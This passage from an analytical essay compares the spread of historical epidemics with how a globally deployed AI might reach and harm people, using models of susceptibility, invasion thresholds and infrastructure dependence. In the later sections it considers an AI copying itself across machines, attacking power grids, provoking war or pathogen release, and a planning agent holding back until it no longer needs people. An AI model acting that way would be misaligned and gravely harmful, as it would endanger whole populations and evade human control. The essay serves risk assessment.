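Critics of the virgin-soil account accept that new diseases killed enormous numbers of people, but deny that they would have killed as many without what the colonisers did. *Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2016), a collection on North America, argues that historians have exaggerated the role of disease, and that war, enslavement, land seizure and forced removal both started epidemics and made them deadlier. A family driven from its fields has less to eat, and malnutrition makes measles more likely to kill.

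The best evidence for their view is that Old World populations died at similar rates when conditions were bad enough. Jones cites Jamestown, the English colony in Virginia, where 80% of the colonists died between 1607 and 1625 amid malnutrition, deficiency diseases and despair. Smallpox killed nearly 40% of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War. Measles killed 40% of infected soldiers during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War. In the South Pacific island populations for which there are estimates, measles killed between 3% and 25% of people, so its lethality can't be treated as a constant.

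Outcomes within the Americas varied greatly too. The Navajo population grew after Europeans arrived, while the people of the Bahamas died out. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, compares the highlands with the coast in three regions. Researchers usually report such losses as r, the population before contact divided by the population afterwards, so the share lost is 1 − 1/r.

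| Region | Period | Highlands: ratio and loss | Coast: ratio and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Andes | Contact to 1571 | 3.4:1, 71% | 58:1, 98% |
| Ecuador | Contact to 1600 | 5.1:1, 80% | 21.1:1, 95% |
| Central Mexico | 1532 to 1608 | 13.2:1, 92% | 26:1, 96% |

The effects of successive epidemics multiply, so differences this large could arise without each disease being vastly more lethal on the coast. If eight epidemics, the minimum that Koch and colleagues count, caused all the deaths, a death rate of 14% in each would leave 30% of the population alive, close to the 29% that survived in the Andean highlands. A rate of 40% in each would leave under 2%, as on the coast. This calculation simplifies the real history, but it shows how much a modest improvement in food or nursing could matter over a century.

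Jones thinks social conditions most likely explain such differences between otherwise similar peoples. The link with altitude suggests that climate mattered as well, and he notes that parasites and intestinal diseases had already weakened people in the Ecuadorian lowlands. The causes are also hard to separate in north-eastern North America. Science News' *Today’s information revolution illuminates diseases spread in the age of discovery* describes a map on which Algonquin-speaking peoples suffered greater losses than Iroquois-speaking ones in the early seventeenth century. Europeans had settled the Algonquin river valleys earlier and more intensively, which could explain the gap, but so could a genetic difference.

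Some of the decline came from falling birth rates rather than extra deaths, and Newson argues that studies have paid too little attention to this. Epidemics killed women of child-bearing age, separated couples and left widows and widowers with few possible partners, especially in small communities. A population that shrinks by 1% a year halves in about 70 years, and Jones calculates that a steady decline of 2.3% a year would remove 90% in a century.

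These accounts imply different things about f, the share of those reached who die. If lack of previous infection explains most of the mortality, f would be high in any unexposed population, even a well-fed one at peace, and only a vaccine or earlier contact could lower it much. If hunger, war and displacement explain most of it, people had some control over f, and the same disease could have killed far fewer. Some of the population loss would then not count toward f, because settlers killed people directly and many children were never born.

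The records are not good enough to divide the losses precisely by cause. Even the death rate of the Mexican smallpox epidemic of 1520 is disputed. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* discusses a claim that the epidemic was mild and killed less than the third to a half of the Aztec population usually assumed. Jones considers the genetic contribution probably unknowable, and concedes that the high losses almost everywhere are compatible with either a shared biological vulnerability or a shared experience of malnutrition and colonial disruption. Outcomes varied so much that f is unlikely to have been a fixed number, but in Iceland in 1707 a disease killed more than a third of a European population that had not been exposed to it for a long time.

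The thought experiment about fast ships has the same result on either account, because the Old World had immunity and was not being conquered by the people who carried the diseases.

### How variation limits an epidemic

Differences between people can also protect a single population in which everyone mixes. The standard way to show this is to calculate an epidemic's final size, z, which is the share of the population infected by the time it ends.

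Take R0 = 3, so that each early case infects three others on average, and assume a well-mixed population, in which anyone can meet anyone. Over the whole epidemic, the infected share z generates an average of 3z infectious contacts per person. If these fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−3z). The people who receive none are the uninfected share, 1 − z, so

z = 1 − exp(−3z),

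which gives z ≈ 0.94. About 94% of people catch the disease.

Now let susceptibility vary. Give each person a value x, with an average of 1, so that someone with x = 0.5 is half as likely as average to catch the disease from a given contact. That person escapes with probability exp(−3xz), and the uninfected share is the average of this quantity over everyone. Suppose x follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 1. About one person in ten then has less than a tenth of the average susceptibility, and one in ten has more than 2.3 times the average. If infectiousness does not depend on x, the average works out to 1/(1 + 3z), so

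z = 1 − 1/(1 + 3z),

and the solution is exactly two-thirds. The disease infects 67% of people instead of 94%, although R0 and the average susceptibility are unchanged. If 30% of infected people die, deaths fall from 28% of the population to 20%. With a coefficient of variation of 2, only about 33% would catch the disease.

The reduction occurs because the most susceptible people tend to catch the disease early, and those who remain are harder to infect. In the 67% case, the third of people still uninfected at the end of the epidemic are, on average, only a third as susceptible as the original population.

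*Superspreading and Heterogeneity in Epidemics* (Kroy, 2022) reviews a more general model by the physicist Frank Jülicher and colleagues, in which susceptibility follows a power law. In this model, a population can reach herd immunity, the point at which too few susceptible people remain for an epidemic to keep growing, after only a few per cent have been infected. As the epidemic proceeds, the distribution of susceptibility settles into a gamma shape like the one used here.

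The calculation leaves out where people live and whom they meet. Kroy explains that infections spread easily within a close-knit group but reach the next one only through a few links, so clustering can make an epidemic smaller than a well-mixed model predicts. Clustering can also concentrate the damage, because when vulnerable people live mainly with one another, resistant people elsewhere do little to shield them. The Americas were an extreme case, because the immune majority of humanity lived across an ocean and could not break chains of infection in a Mexican town.

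The calculation also ignores the possibility that people who are easily infected may infect more people than average, which would make the epidemic start faster but run out of such people sooner. It covers only one wave, with no births, fading immunity or mutation. It also treats the death rate as fixed, but an epidemic that makes everyone ill at once may kill more of them because nobody is well enough to nurse them.

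It also treats the pathogen as fixed. Black suggested that measles adapts to each host's immune system and becomes more dangerous to the next host if their immune systems are similar, so a population with little genetic variety would suffer more. Jones finds this plausible but speculative as an explanation of what happened in the Americas.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that harm passes from person to person. An epidemic limits itself because each resistant person also protects others by not passing the disease on. An agent that reaches each person directly does not depend on chains of transmission. Suppose it exposes everyone to the same fixed dose s, however many people it has already harmed. The share harmed is then 1 − exp(−s) if people are equally susceptible, and 1 − 1/(1 + s) if susceptibility varies as described above. At s = 3 these shares are 95% and 75%, so variation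 still reduces the harm, though less than in the epidemic. At s = 30 they are almost 100% and 97%.

Such variation mostly delays the harm from an agent that keeps trying. Three per cent of eight billion people is still 240 million, but the share of people spared keeps shrinking as the dose grows. Lasting protection requires some people whom the agent cannot harm at all, or something that stops it. A persistent AI might not stop the way an epidemic eventually does for lack of people to infect.

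### Who could be the Old World for AI?

A group could have the advantage against advanced AI that Europeans had against smallpox only if its earlier experience still protected it when the dangerous version arrived.

Banks, technology companies and governments that have used AI for years are the obvious candidates for lower susceptibility. They may know how it fails, and they can pay for security staff and defensive software. Their accidents with weaker systems might work like childhood infections, causing damage they can survive and learn from. Experience with a different system could also protect them, as infection with cowpox, a mild relative of smallpox, protects people against smallpox.

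But immunity to smallpox lasted because the virus stayed much the same. AI systems change from year to year, more like influenza, which can reinfect people because its surface proteins change. A capable AI could also study a particular defence and look for a way around it. And unlike smallpox survivors, who did not depend on the virus, early adopters gain their experience by relying on AI, so a failure could hurt them more than anyone.

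People who depend very little on AI, such as a farmer with a hand pump and a store of grain, would cope with the collapse of AI-run payment or power systems much better than people in a large city. For this kind of harm, long contact with AI makes people more susceptible, which reverses the pattern of 1492.

Their advantage is weaker against a deliberate attack, where they are more like the peoples of the Americas before 1492, who were safe while nothing reached them but had no experience of what was coming. Self-sufficiency also does not prevent dispossession. The land seizures and removals that Cameron and colleagues describe harmed people who had not depended on anything the settlers brought.

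So early adopters might be better prepared than self-sufficient people for an attack but worse placed in a breakdown. This gives some support to the case for calm, since an event that devastates one group could leave much of the other alive. Anyone arguing that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone has to explain how it would harm both groups.

The comparison with the Old World works best if some people use AI against others. A state could use AI-run weapons or cyberattacks to ruin its rivals while its own citizens went unharmed, so the losses would again be regional. But the Spaniards who brought smallpox to Mexico were immune, so they were safe without having to control the virus. The citizens of a state armed with AI would be safe only while their government could control the system, and if it lost control, they might be the first people the system could reach.

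## Slow spread and what happens when distant places are joined

Slow spread is the remaining limit in the argument about AI. It gives people time to prepare, if they know how. It also lets some outbreaks run out of people to infect before anyone carries them to the next population, which is then spared even if it never hears of the outbreak.

### Centuries, months and weeks

Smallpox took more than three centuries to spread around the world from the Caribbean. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, it appeared on Hispaniola in 1507, killed whole tribes and then died out. An outbreak in 1517 killed about a third of the island's native people, and this time the disease spread to Cuba in 1518, Puerto Rico in 1519 and the Mexican coast in 1520. It took five months to get from the coast to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, roughly 300 km inland.

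Colombia, then part of New Granada, had its first smallpox epidemic only in 1558, as reported in *Comment on the article “With regard to the bicentennial of the independence of Colombia”*. It killed more than 40,000 people, and later epidemics came about 20 years apart. Smallpox reached the Pacific much later. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024), in *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, date its first arrival to 1788 in Australia, 1853 in Hawaii and 1863 on Easter Island. Measles did not reach Tonga until 1893.

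The influenza of 1918 covered similar distances in months, and most of the deaths came within half a year. COVID-19 spread faster. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and by 11 March 2020 the World Health Organization had counted cases in 114 countries.

These dates are not quite comparable, because laboratory tests can detect a single infected traveller, whereas an arrival in 1530 that infected a handful of people would probably have left no record. The older diseases may therefore have travelled somewhat faster than the records show, but that can hardly explain the difference between three centuries and ten weeks.

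The slower disease did not leave people better prepared. Smallpox reached New Granada in 1558, half a century after the first Caribbean outbreak, and many people there lived out their lives in that time without being exposed to it. But the delay did little for those alive when it arrived, because nobody there knew how to prevent the disease. The first known variolation in Spanish America, a deliberate infection with material from smallpox sores to produce a milder case, took place in the city of Popayán around 1738. In 2020 people had only weeks before the virus arrived, but they had tests and the means to close borders, and within a year they had vaccines. The value of a delay depends on how fast the harm spreads compared with how fast people can find and use a remedy.

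### Outbreaks that ended at sea

Travel by ship slowed the spread of diseases partly because outbreaks could end during the voyage. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith simulated outbreaks among 100 people on a ship, none of them immune and one infected at departure. The disease incubated for five days on average, and people were then contagious for another five.

On voyages of 40 days or more, a disease with an R0 of 2 was more likely to reach port than one with an R0 of 8. The more contagious disease almost certainly survived voyages of up to 33 days, but its chances fell quickly on longer ones because nearly everyone on board had already had it. Many outbreaks of the less contagious disease ended early by chance, but those that took hold lasted longer.

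Crossings from Europe to the Americas in the sixteenth century took about 35 to 70 days. *Reply to Uzoigwe* (2024) estimates that if one person with smallpox or measles had boarded Columbus's Santa María in 1492, the disease would have had roughly a 25% chance of surviving the voyage, so a single ship would probably have arrived free of infection. But if ten ships had each set out with one infected person and the same odds, the chance that none brought the disease ashore would have been only about 6%.

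Steamships removed much of this protection. The median voyage from Panama to San Francisco in 1850–52 took 63 days by sail and 20 by steam, and the median steamer carried 196 passengers, compared with 53 for a sailing ship. The crossing from Liverpool to New York took five or six weeks by sail, and later as little as six days by steam. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* lists eight known importations of smallpox to Liverpool in 1900, including one ship from Boston with nineteen cases on board.

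A disease that reached port could still die out on land. Boston went decades between smallpox outbreaks in the eighteenth century, whereas London, a much larger city, recorded cases every year from 1664. In a small town, there were soon too few people left who had not had the disease, and a new outbreak required both enough births to replace them and another infected ship.

### From a moving front to scattered outbreaks

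The Black Death advanced across Europe as a front, at about 800 km a year. It entered from the Mediterranean in 1347 and reached Scandinavia and Russia in 1350. Smallpox moved inland from the Mexican coast at a similar pace, covering 300 km in five months, or about 700 km a year.

In *The small-world effect is a modern phenomenon*, Marvel, Martin and colleagues (2013) used the steady front to infer how medieval Europeans were connected. They proved that in a standard model of spatial spread, a front can advance at constant speed only if contact between people falls off exponentially, or faster, with distance. If contacts halved with every 50 km, for example, people 1,000 km apart would meet about a million times less often than close neighbours. They concluded that most pairs of people in fourteenth-century Europe were linked only by long chains of contacts, if at all.

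Their mathematical condition is probably too strict. The model treats infection as a smooth quantity, so a tiny fraction of an infected person can reach a distant town and start an outbreak there. Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, simulated individual jumps instead. They studied the spread of a beneficial mutation, but their results apply to diseases by analogy. On a flat surface, the outcome depends on how quickly long jumps become rarer:

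- If doubling the distance makes longer jumps more than eight times rarer, the spread still settles into a front with a steady speed.
- If it makes them between four and eight times rarer, jumps start new outbreaks ahead of the front, and the spread accelerates.
- If it makes them less than four times rarer, very long jumps dominate, and the spread eventually outpaces any fixed power of time, though it stays slower than exponential growth.

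The Black Death's steady front therefore shows that long journeys were rare, but not that their frequency fell exponentially with distance. Their rarity alone distinguishes that period from the present, when trips range from tens to thousands of kilometres and long ones are far more common. New strains of influenza now appear in distant places almost simultaneously, so there may be no approaching front to watch.

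### The invasion threshold

A disease with an R0 above 1 can grow within a city and still fail to spread far beyond it. *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (Colizza and Vespignani, 2008) works out the conditions for this in a metapopulation, which is a set of separate populations, such as cities, linked by travellers. In the model, anyone can meet anyone else within a city, but the disease reaches another city only if someone travels there while contagious.

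Their example is a mild, influenza-like disease with an R0 of 1.1 and a contagious period of three days. Suppose 20 people leave each city every day.

1. An outbreak infects about 17% of a city before it ends.
2. Over the whole outbreak, about 20 × 0.17 × 3 ≈ 10 people leave while contagious. The size of the city cancels out, because in a larger city each resident is less likely to be among the 20 travellers.
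3. Most of these arrivals infect too few people to start anything lasting. When R0 is just above 1, the chance that one arrival sets off an outbreak is roughly R0 − 1, here one in ten.
4. Each infected city therefore passes the disease to about 10 × 0.1 = 1 other city.

In symbols, if T people leave each day, the outbreak infects a share α of the city, and people stay contagious for d days, then

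R* ≈ T × α × d × (R0 − 1).

R* is the average number of cities to which one infected city passes the disease, so it does for cities what R0 does for people. If R* is below 1, the disease dies out after reaching a few cities, even though R0 is above 1 in each. The value R* = 1 is the invasion threshold, and in the example it takes about 20 travellers a day to reach it. (The formula leaves out a small correction for travellers who return to the city that the disease came from.)

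The threshold offers much less protection against more contagious diseases. At an R0 of 2, about 80% of a city would catch the disease, and each contagious arrival would have an even chance of starting an outbreak. Fewer than one traveller a day would be enough to cross the threshold.

It also falls when some cities have many more connections than others. A hub with 100 routes is ten times as likely to receive the disease as a city with ten, and can then pass it to ten times as many places. Colizza and Vespignani calculate that on the worldwide air network, the disease in the example could spread globally even if the quietest routes carried about 0.003 travellers a day, or about one a year. The quietest real routes carry about 0.01 a day.

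The figure of 20 covers all the routes out of a city, so it is not directly comparable with 0.003. If every city had ten routes, each route would need just over two travellers a day to reach the threshold. On the air network, a route between two airports with ten connections each would need only about 0.03 travellers a day. By this calculation, the unevenness of the network lowers the threshold nearly eightyfold, which helps to explain why cutting travel by less than 90% does little to slow a pandemic.

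Immunity makes it harder for a disease to invade new places, because fewer people catch it and fewer carry it elsewhere. But *Age-specific contacts and travel patterns in the spatial spread of 2009 H1N1*, which applies the threshold to the 2009 influenza pandemic, finds that the immunity some older adults already had made only a small difference.

All this protection depends on the outbreak ending. If people can catch the disease again after recovering, it may persist in the first city indefinitely, and a contagious traveller will eventually carry it elsewhere, even if travel is below the threshold.

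### A model in which links let aggressive germs escape

Colizza and Vespignani treat the disease as unchanging. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, let the pathogen evolve and asked how much long-distance contact it could survive. Their model is a square grid in which each site is empty, holds healthy hosts or holds infected hosts. At every step:

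- Healthy hosts spread into each connected empty site with probability g. At g = 0.05, filling a particular empty site next door takes them 20 steps on average.
- The pathogen spreads from an infected site to each connected site with healthy hosts, with a probability called its transmissibility.
- An infected site becomes empty with probability v, because the pathogen has used up its hosts and dies with them. At v = 0.2, this takes five steps on average.
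- New infections occasionally have a slightly higher or lower transmissibility than the one they came from.

At first, each site connects only to its four neighbours. A highly transmissible strain spreads quickly, uses up the hosts around it and dies out, while less transmissible strains survive elsewhere on the grid. Transmissibility therefore settles at a level the population can sustain, even though lower transmissibility gives a strain no short-term advantage.

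In a well-mixed population this check disappears. Aggressive strains take hosts from restrained ones everywhere, and transmissibility keeps rising. *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* (2018) describes this in standard epidemic models, where evolution raises R0 until a pathogen in a finite population runs out of hosts and dies out.

Rauch and Bar-Yam then joined distant parts of the grid by redirecting a share p of the links to random sites. At p = 0 all contact is local, and at p = 1 the population is well mixed. They ran the model for 100,000 generations, several times for each value of p, and recorded how often hosts and pathogen both survived to the end. On a grid of 250 by 250 sites, the outcome changed abruptly from coexistence to extinction once p passed a critical value. The table gives this value for different settings.

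| Chance that an infected site empties, v | g = 0.05 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | Stable at every p |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

(The published table labels the middle column 0.01, apparently a misprint, because the simulations elsewhere in the paper use 0.1.)

With v at 0.2, a fourfold increase in g raises the critical share from one link in a thousand to almost half. Rauch and Bar-Yam connect these differences to the size of the host patches a pathogen lives in. An aggressive strain survives longer in a large patch, so it has more chances to jump to a distant patch before its own runs out of hosts. In their fit, quadrupling the area of the patches cuts the critical share to an eighth.

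The critical values also depend on the kind of link. They rose roughly three- to tenfold when the pathogen could jump to a random site each time instead of using fixed links. With random jumps and v and g both at 0.2, hosts and pathogen coexisted at every p. So the model has no single tipping point that could be applied to the real world, and some versions have none at all. The more general warning is that a population can have a good deal of long-distance contact without obvious trouble and then collapse after a small increase.

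### Does connection bring human extinction?

In *Transition to extinction*, an essay for general readers, Bar-Yam (2016) writes that at the model's critical point "the entire host population dies", and suggests that growing travel may be bringing human civilisation close to such a threshold. This goes much further than the original paper, which reports that the pathogen dies out and decimates its hosts, and that the hosts become extinct only sometimes.

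The essay's survival graph is easy to misread for the same reason. The curve falls from one to zero as links increase, but in the 2006 paper it shows the chance that hosts and pathogen both last. It therefore falls to zero whenever the pathogen dies out, even if the surviving hosts refill the grid.

Several features of the model also make it a poor guide to human deaths. Every infected site eventually becomes empty, so nobody recovers or becomes immune. In the death-fraction identity, f is therefore 1 by assumption, and the simulations can only show how exposure changes. Transmissibility evolves while v stays fixed, so the model gives no reason to think more travel would make germs deadlier to the people they infect.

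The hosts also have no medicine or quarantine, and do not change their behaviour as others die. Bar-Yam acknowledges that his analysis leaves out people's responses and that nobody knows how near the tipping point is. He suggests that cancelled flights may be one reason only a handful of Ebola cases occurred outside West Africa during the 2014 epidemic.

Slow human reproduction counts against this argument. People replace their dead far more slowly than germs multiply, which corresponds to a low g, and the model is least stable when g is low. But although a low g makes the coexistence of hosts and pathogen more fragile, it doesn't necessarily make the last host more likely to die.

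In some other models, long-distance links keep a disease going. *Does host contact structure reduce pathogen diversity?* uses a grid of 800 by 800 sites and a disease that people can catch more than once. The infection dies out by chance when there are too few long-distance links. Whether contact sustains a pathogen or makes it cause its own extinction depends on how the pathogen affects its hosts, so even among germs, connection does not always lead to extinction.

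Rauch and Bar-Yam's work still supports a narrower but still unwelcome conclusion, that local burn-out can hold back the most aggressive strains and long-distance travel can let them escape it.

### Regions joined for a limited time

The timing of a separation matters as well as the number of links. Shabani and Täuber (2026), in *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction*, simulated two neighbouring regions of 100 by 100 people, who could catch the disease again after recovering. In one region the disease spread so weakly that it died out in about 96% of runs when the region was isolated, usually within 2,000 steps. The disease spread more easily in the other region.

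When Shabani and Täuber joined the regions, infection from the stronger region reached the border after about 1,770 steps on average. They cut the connection at different times and checked whether the weaker region was still infected at step 10,000, counting only runs in which the stronger region was still infected too. The infection persisted in the weaker region in about 70% of these runs when the cut came at step 2,000, and in nearly all of them when it came at step 2,700 or later. By then the infection had spread widely enough in the weaker region to sustain itself without new arrivals.

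A single passing wave could have the same effect. When recovery made people in the stronger region permanently immune, the outbreak passed through that region only once, but in about 92% of the runs in which it reached the border, the infection still took hold in the weaker region and lasted. The regions stayed joined in these runs, so the results do not show how early the connection would have had to be cut to prevent this.

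If recovery brought permanent immunity in both regions, the disease could still cross the border and cause a large second outbreak, but both outbreaks ended. Smallpox most resembles this last case, because survivors rarely caught it again. But the model leaves out births, and in a city as large as London there were always new children to infect. Cutting contact with such a city could protect other places but would not have ended smallpox within it.

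### What carries over to software

An AI that works through networks could reach distant places far sooner than any ship or aircraft. People might still have time to respond between its arrival and the damage, though how much warning they would get is a separate question.

The invasion threshold also applies to programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Each copy has to reach another vulnerable machine and run there, and a program will die out if its copies do this less than once each on average. Highly connected machines would make spread easier, as busy airports do for influenza. But a program can try again using almost no resources, so even a tiny chance of success per attempt may add up to near certainty. When a company installs the same AI in every region, the AI does not have to spread from one region to another, so the threshold does not apply.

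Burn-out is the part of the epidemic comparison that applies least well to software. A germ that kills people quickly destroys its own means of spreading, but software runs on machines, and harming people does not remove any of them. A program can lose its hosts if engineers repair the flaw it uses, much as people become immune, or if it damages the computers and power stations it depends on. An AI that needed people to maintain this equipment could also disable itself by killing too many of them.

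That last limit would offer little protection. An agent could do enormous harm before the power failed, as the aggressive strains in Rauch and Bar-Yam's model do before they run out of hosts. An agent that could plan might avoid the limit altogether by holding back until it no longer needed people, which a germ cannot do. Whether any AI could reach that point is debatable.

Cutting a connection would work only against some AI systems. If an AI runs in a distant data centre, disconnecting a region in time stops the AI from acting in that region through the network. If copies already run on local machines, disconnecting keeps new copies out but leaves the existing ones in place, just as a late cut left the infection in place in Shabani and Täuber's weaker region.

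## Which people an AI reaches, directly or through what they depend on

Premise 3 of the argument about AI holds that a globally deployed AI reaches all populations through shared infrastructure. A person can be within its reach in three ways:

- Direct reach covers people who use the AI.
- Reach through dependence covers people who rely on something the AI runs or could disrupt, such as a power grid or a fertiliser plant, even if they have never used AI themselves.
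- Physical reach covers people whom its effects on the physical world would touch whatever they use, for example through a weapon or a disease.

Each kind of exposure has its own value of e in the death-fraction identity. Someone who escapes one kind can still be exposed to another, so the number of users is a poor estimate of how many people an AI could harm.

### Who uses AI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. That is about 14% of humanity, roughly the share that lived in the Americas in 1492.

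According to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15–64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first. About 65% of humanity is in that age range, so the estimate, which covers many AI tools, comes to roughly a billion people, fewer than OpenAI claims for its own services alone.

The two figures measure slightly different things, since one person may have several accounts and some users are younger than 15 or older than 64. Microsoft scales up activity on its own platforms to each country's population. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* reports doubts about whether this captures real use in countries where Microsoft's products have a small market share. The method can also overstate use, because it counts anyone who visits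 one of 19 tools even once as a user. By either figure, most people do not use these services.

AI use varies widely between countries. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate, at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%. The United States, where many of the leading systems come from, was at only 31.3% in the first quarter, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's figure for China that quarter was 16.4%, but earlier official Chinese statistics were much higher. In the second quarter, the average was 28.8% in the countries Microsoft groups as the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap is widening.

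The Global South has a lower rate of AI use but must still have about two-thirds of the users, because the two averages give 18.8% worldwide only if about four-fifths of working-age people live there. With one adult in six using AI, the region is also not isolated in the way American Samoa was in 1918.

The figures are least reliable where use is probably lowest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft has too little data to estimate some countries separately, including many in sub-Saharan Africa, and gives them the average for their region. The figures also leave out AI features built into other software, such as office programs and company systems. AI can also affect people who have never opened a chatbot, such as those whose bank uses it to approve loans or whose clinic uses it to read X-rays.

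### The people offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries, where 57% of those aged 10 and over own a mobile phone.

Roughly 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline have mobile coverage but do not go online, partly because of price. About 97% of humanity is within range of at least a 3G network, which leaves some 250 million people without coverage. In the least developed countries, the median mobile broadband plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the usual affordability target. Distance could keep influenza out of a place indefinitely, but governments and companies are trying to lower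 the price of going online and teach people digital skills. The number of people offline fell by about 100 million in the past year.

People can be offline and still depend on the same systems as everyone else. ITU reports that 76% of people are online worldwide, including 82% of urban residents and 63% of rural residents. These figures imply that about two-thirds of humanity lives in urban areas, and so do roughly half of the people who are offline. These roughly one billion offline urban residents have no direct contact with AI, but many of them buy their food and get piped water, as their online neighbours do.

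### From a failed grid to hunger

In their review of refuges, Jehn and colleagues use "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" to mean the disruption of infrastructure and industry across a continent or the whole world. They think this would most likely happen through a long blackout, because almost everything else needs electricity. Hypothetical causes include solar storms, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, globally coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work.

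A blackout can prolong itself because engineers have to communicate to restart a grid, and phone and data networks need electricity. The engineers may have to rely on batteries, generators or shortwave radio. They also need power stations with "black start" capability, which can start up without drawing power from the grid.

Meanwhile, card payments stop, so a shop with full shelves may struggle to sell its food, and an importer cannot pay a supplier abroad. Filling stations cannot pump fuel, which soon stops lorries and tractors. Cold stores warm up and the food in them spoils. Factories that make fertiliser and medicine close, and countries that import these goods start to use up their stocks. If only the data networks fail, pumps and refrigerators keep running, but companies lose the systems they use to order, pay for and track deliveries.

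Production can fall by more than the physical damage alone would cause, because an intact factory still stops if it lacks one essential part or material. Jehn and colleagues give the example of Japan in the Second World War, where production fell by about 80%, more than the damage to industrial capacity alone would suggest.

Some of the infrastructure a country depends on lies outside its borders. GPS satellites, undersea cables, the Panama Canal and Taiwan's chip factories serve much of the world, and most countries that rely on them could not repair them.

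A global loss of infrastructure would affect farming very differently from place to place. Moersdorf and colleagues modelled how far it would reduce yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and Jehn and colleagues draw on their results. Regions that already use little fertiliser or pesticide, as many of the world's smallholders do, should keep producing about as much food as they do now. But this kind of farming already has lower yields, so it leaves less food to spare for others.

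Whether people go hungry depends on transport and storage as well as on harvests. In simple terms,

food that reaches people = harvest × share delivered.

Suppose, for illustration, that the harvest falls by a third and a quarter of the remainder spoils or cannot be moved. People would then receive, on average, about half as much food as before (0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50). The shortfall would be greatest in the places furthest from the fields.

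### Attacks on the grid

An AI that runs part of a power grid could fail or act against the people who depend on the grid, and one with no role there could still break in, as human attackers have done. Counts of AI users therefore leave out people who don't use AI but depend on systems it could disrupt, and a government cannot protect its citizens from an AI attack just by refusing to adopt AI.

When Russian hackers disrupted the digital parts of Ukraine's grid, the operators went back to controlling it by hand. Jehn and colleagues think that countries with older grids are likely to be more resilient to large cyberattacks, because modern grids are less likely to have a manual mode. Hard-wiring the controls, so that nobody can change them remotely, can restore some of this resilience. Manual control requires enough trained people, and it would not help much if an attack had destroyed the equipment.

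Other protections have drawbacks too. The many cross-border links in Europe's grid let countries supply one another when something breaks, but they can also be a weakness, and Jehn and colleagues cite the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as an example. Heavy spinning turbines give a grid inertia, which steadies it after a sudden fault. Grids that rely mainly on wind and solar power have less of it. But small, local power sources make it easier to split a grid into "microgrids" that can keep running separately.

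### Which regions would fare better

Jehn and colleagues looked for countries that combine the features useful in an infrastructure loss. The table lists their main candidates and Cuba, which lacks the democratic institutions they looked for but has experience of shortages.

| Country | What would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Large food producer with a good industrial base | Needs trade to continue |
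| New Zealand | Grows its own food, makes nitrogen fertiliser and may have enough phosphorus in its soils for years or decades | Small industrial base, and needs trade to continue |
| Switzerland | Hydropower and a grid with high inertia | Small and dependent on trade |
| Uruguay | Hydropower and a grid with high inertia | Limited industrial base |
| Cuba | Has coped with limited trade and little fertiliser, pesticide and fuel | One-party rule |

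No source in the review named Switzerland or Uruguay as resilient to infrastructure loss. The reviewers inferred their resilience from what each country is like, and they say other countries may fit just as well.

A high-tech country has better cyber defences and can repair more, but it also has more digital systems to lose. Jehn and colleagues expect that even Australia and New Zealand would struggle if they lost their imports of medicine, fuel and fertiliser.

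The places most at risk from this danger differ from those most at risk in the contact epidemics. A Pacific village far from any port was relatively safe from influenza in 1918 because ships rarely called, and it would be relatively safe in an infrastructure collapse because it does not need their cargo. A remote mining town that flies in its food might have escaped the influenza but would be among the first places to go hungry in a collapse.

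### Effects that reach everyone

Physical reach does not depend on how many people use an AI or how many systems it runs. An AI used only inside one laboratory could have it if it could design a dangerous pathogen and get someone to release it, while a chatbot with a billion users might not. Premise 3 is based on shared infrastructure, which supports reach through dependence but does not show that an AI could cause harm where no infrastructure exists.

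The most global physical effects known are those that block sunlight. If an AI provoked a large nuclear war, soot from burning cities could dim the sun over most of the planet, and even a farmer on another continent who owned nothing electrical would be exposed. In the death-fraction identity, e would then be close to 1 everywhere, but f would still be uneven. Jehn and colleagues expect the greatest cooling at high northern latitudes, while the Southern Hemisphere would cool less and the ocean would moderate temperatures on islands. Fish catches would probably fall in most places, however, which would be a disadvantage for islands.

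Whether an AI could bring about any of these events is a separate question, and adoption figures cannot answer it.

### An office worker, a farmer and a village

An office worker in a large city may well use AI at work, although even in the United States only about a third of working-age people do. Stopping would make little difference to her exposure, because she would still buy all her food and depend on electric pumps for her water. If a payment system failed for a day, she could borrow cash or eat what was in the cupboard. If the power failed across the country for months, she might have to leave, along with millions of others. Jehn and colleagues write that urban areas would "quickly become death traps" because they need a continuous supply of food and other goods from outside. Her city would also be a likely target in a war, and a new disease would probably infect more people there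 than in the countryside.

An AI cannot directly reach a farmer without a phone. But he buys imported fertiliser, so he depends on factories, ships and a merchant who may need a working bank. If the supply stopped, he would notice nothing until the next planting, because the crop in his field already has its fertiliser.

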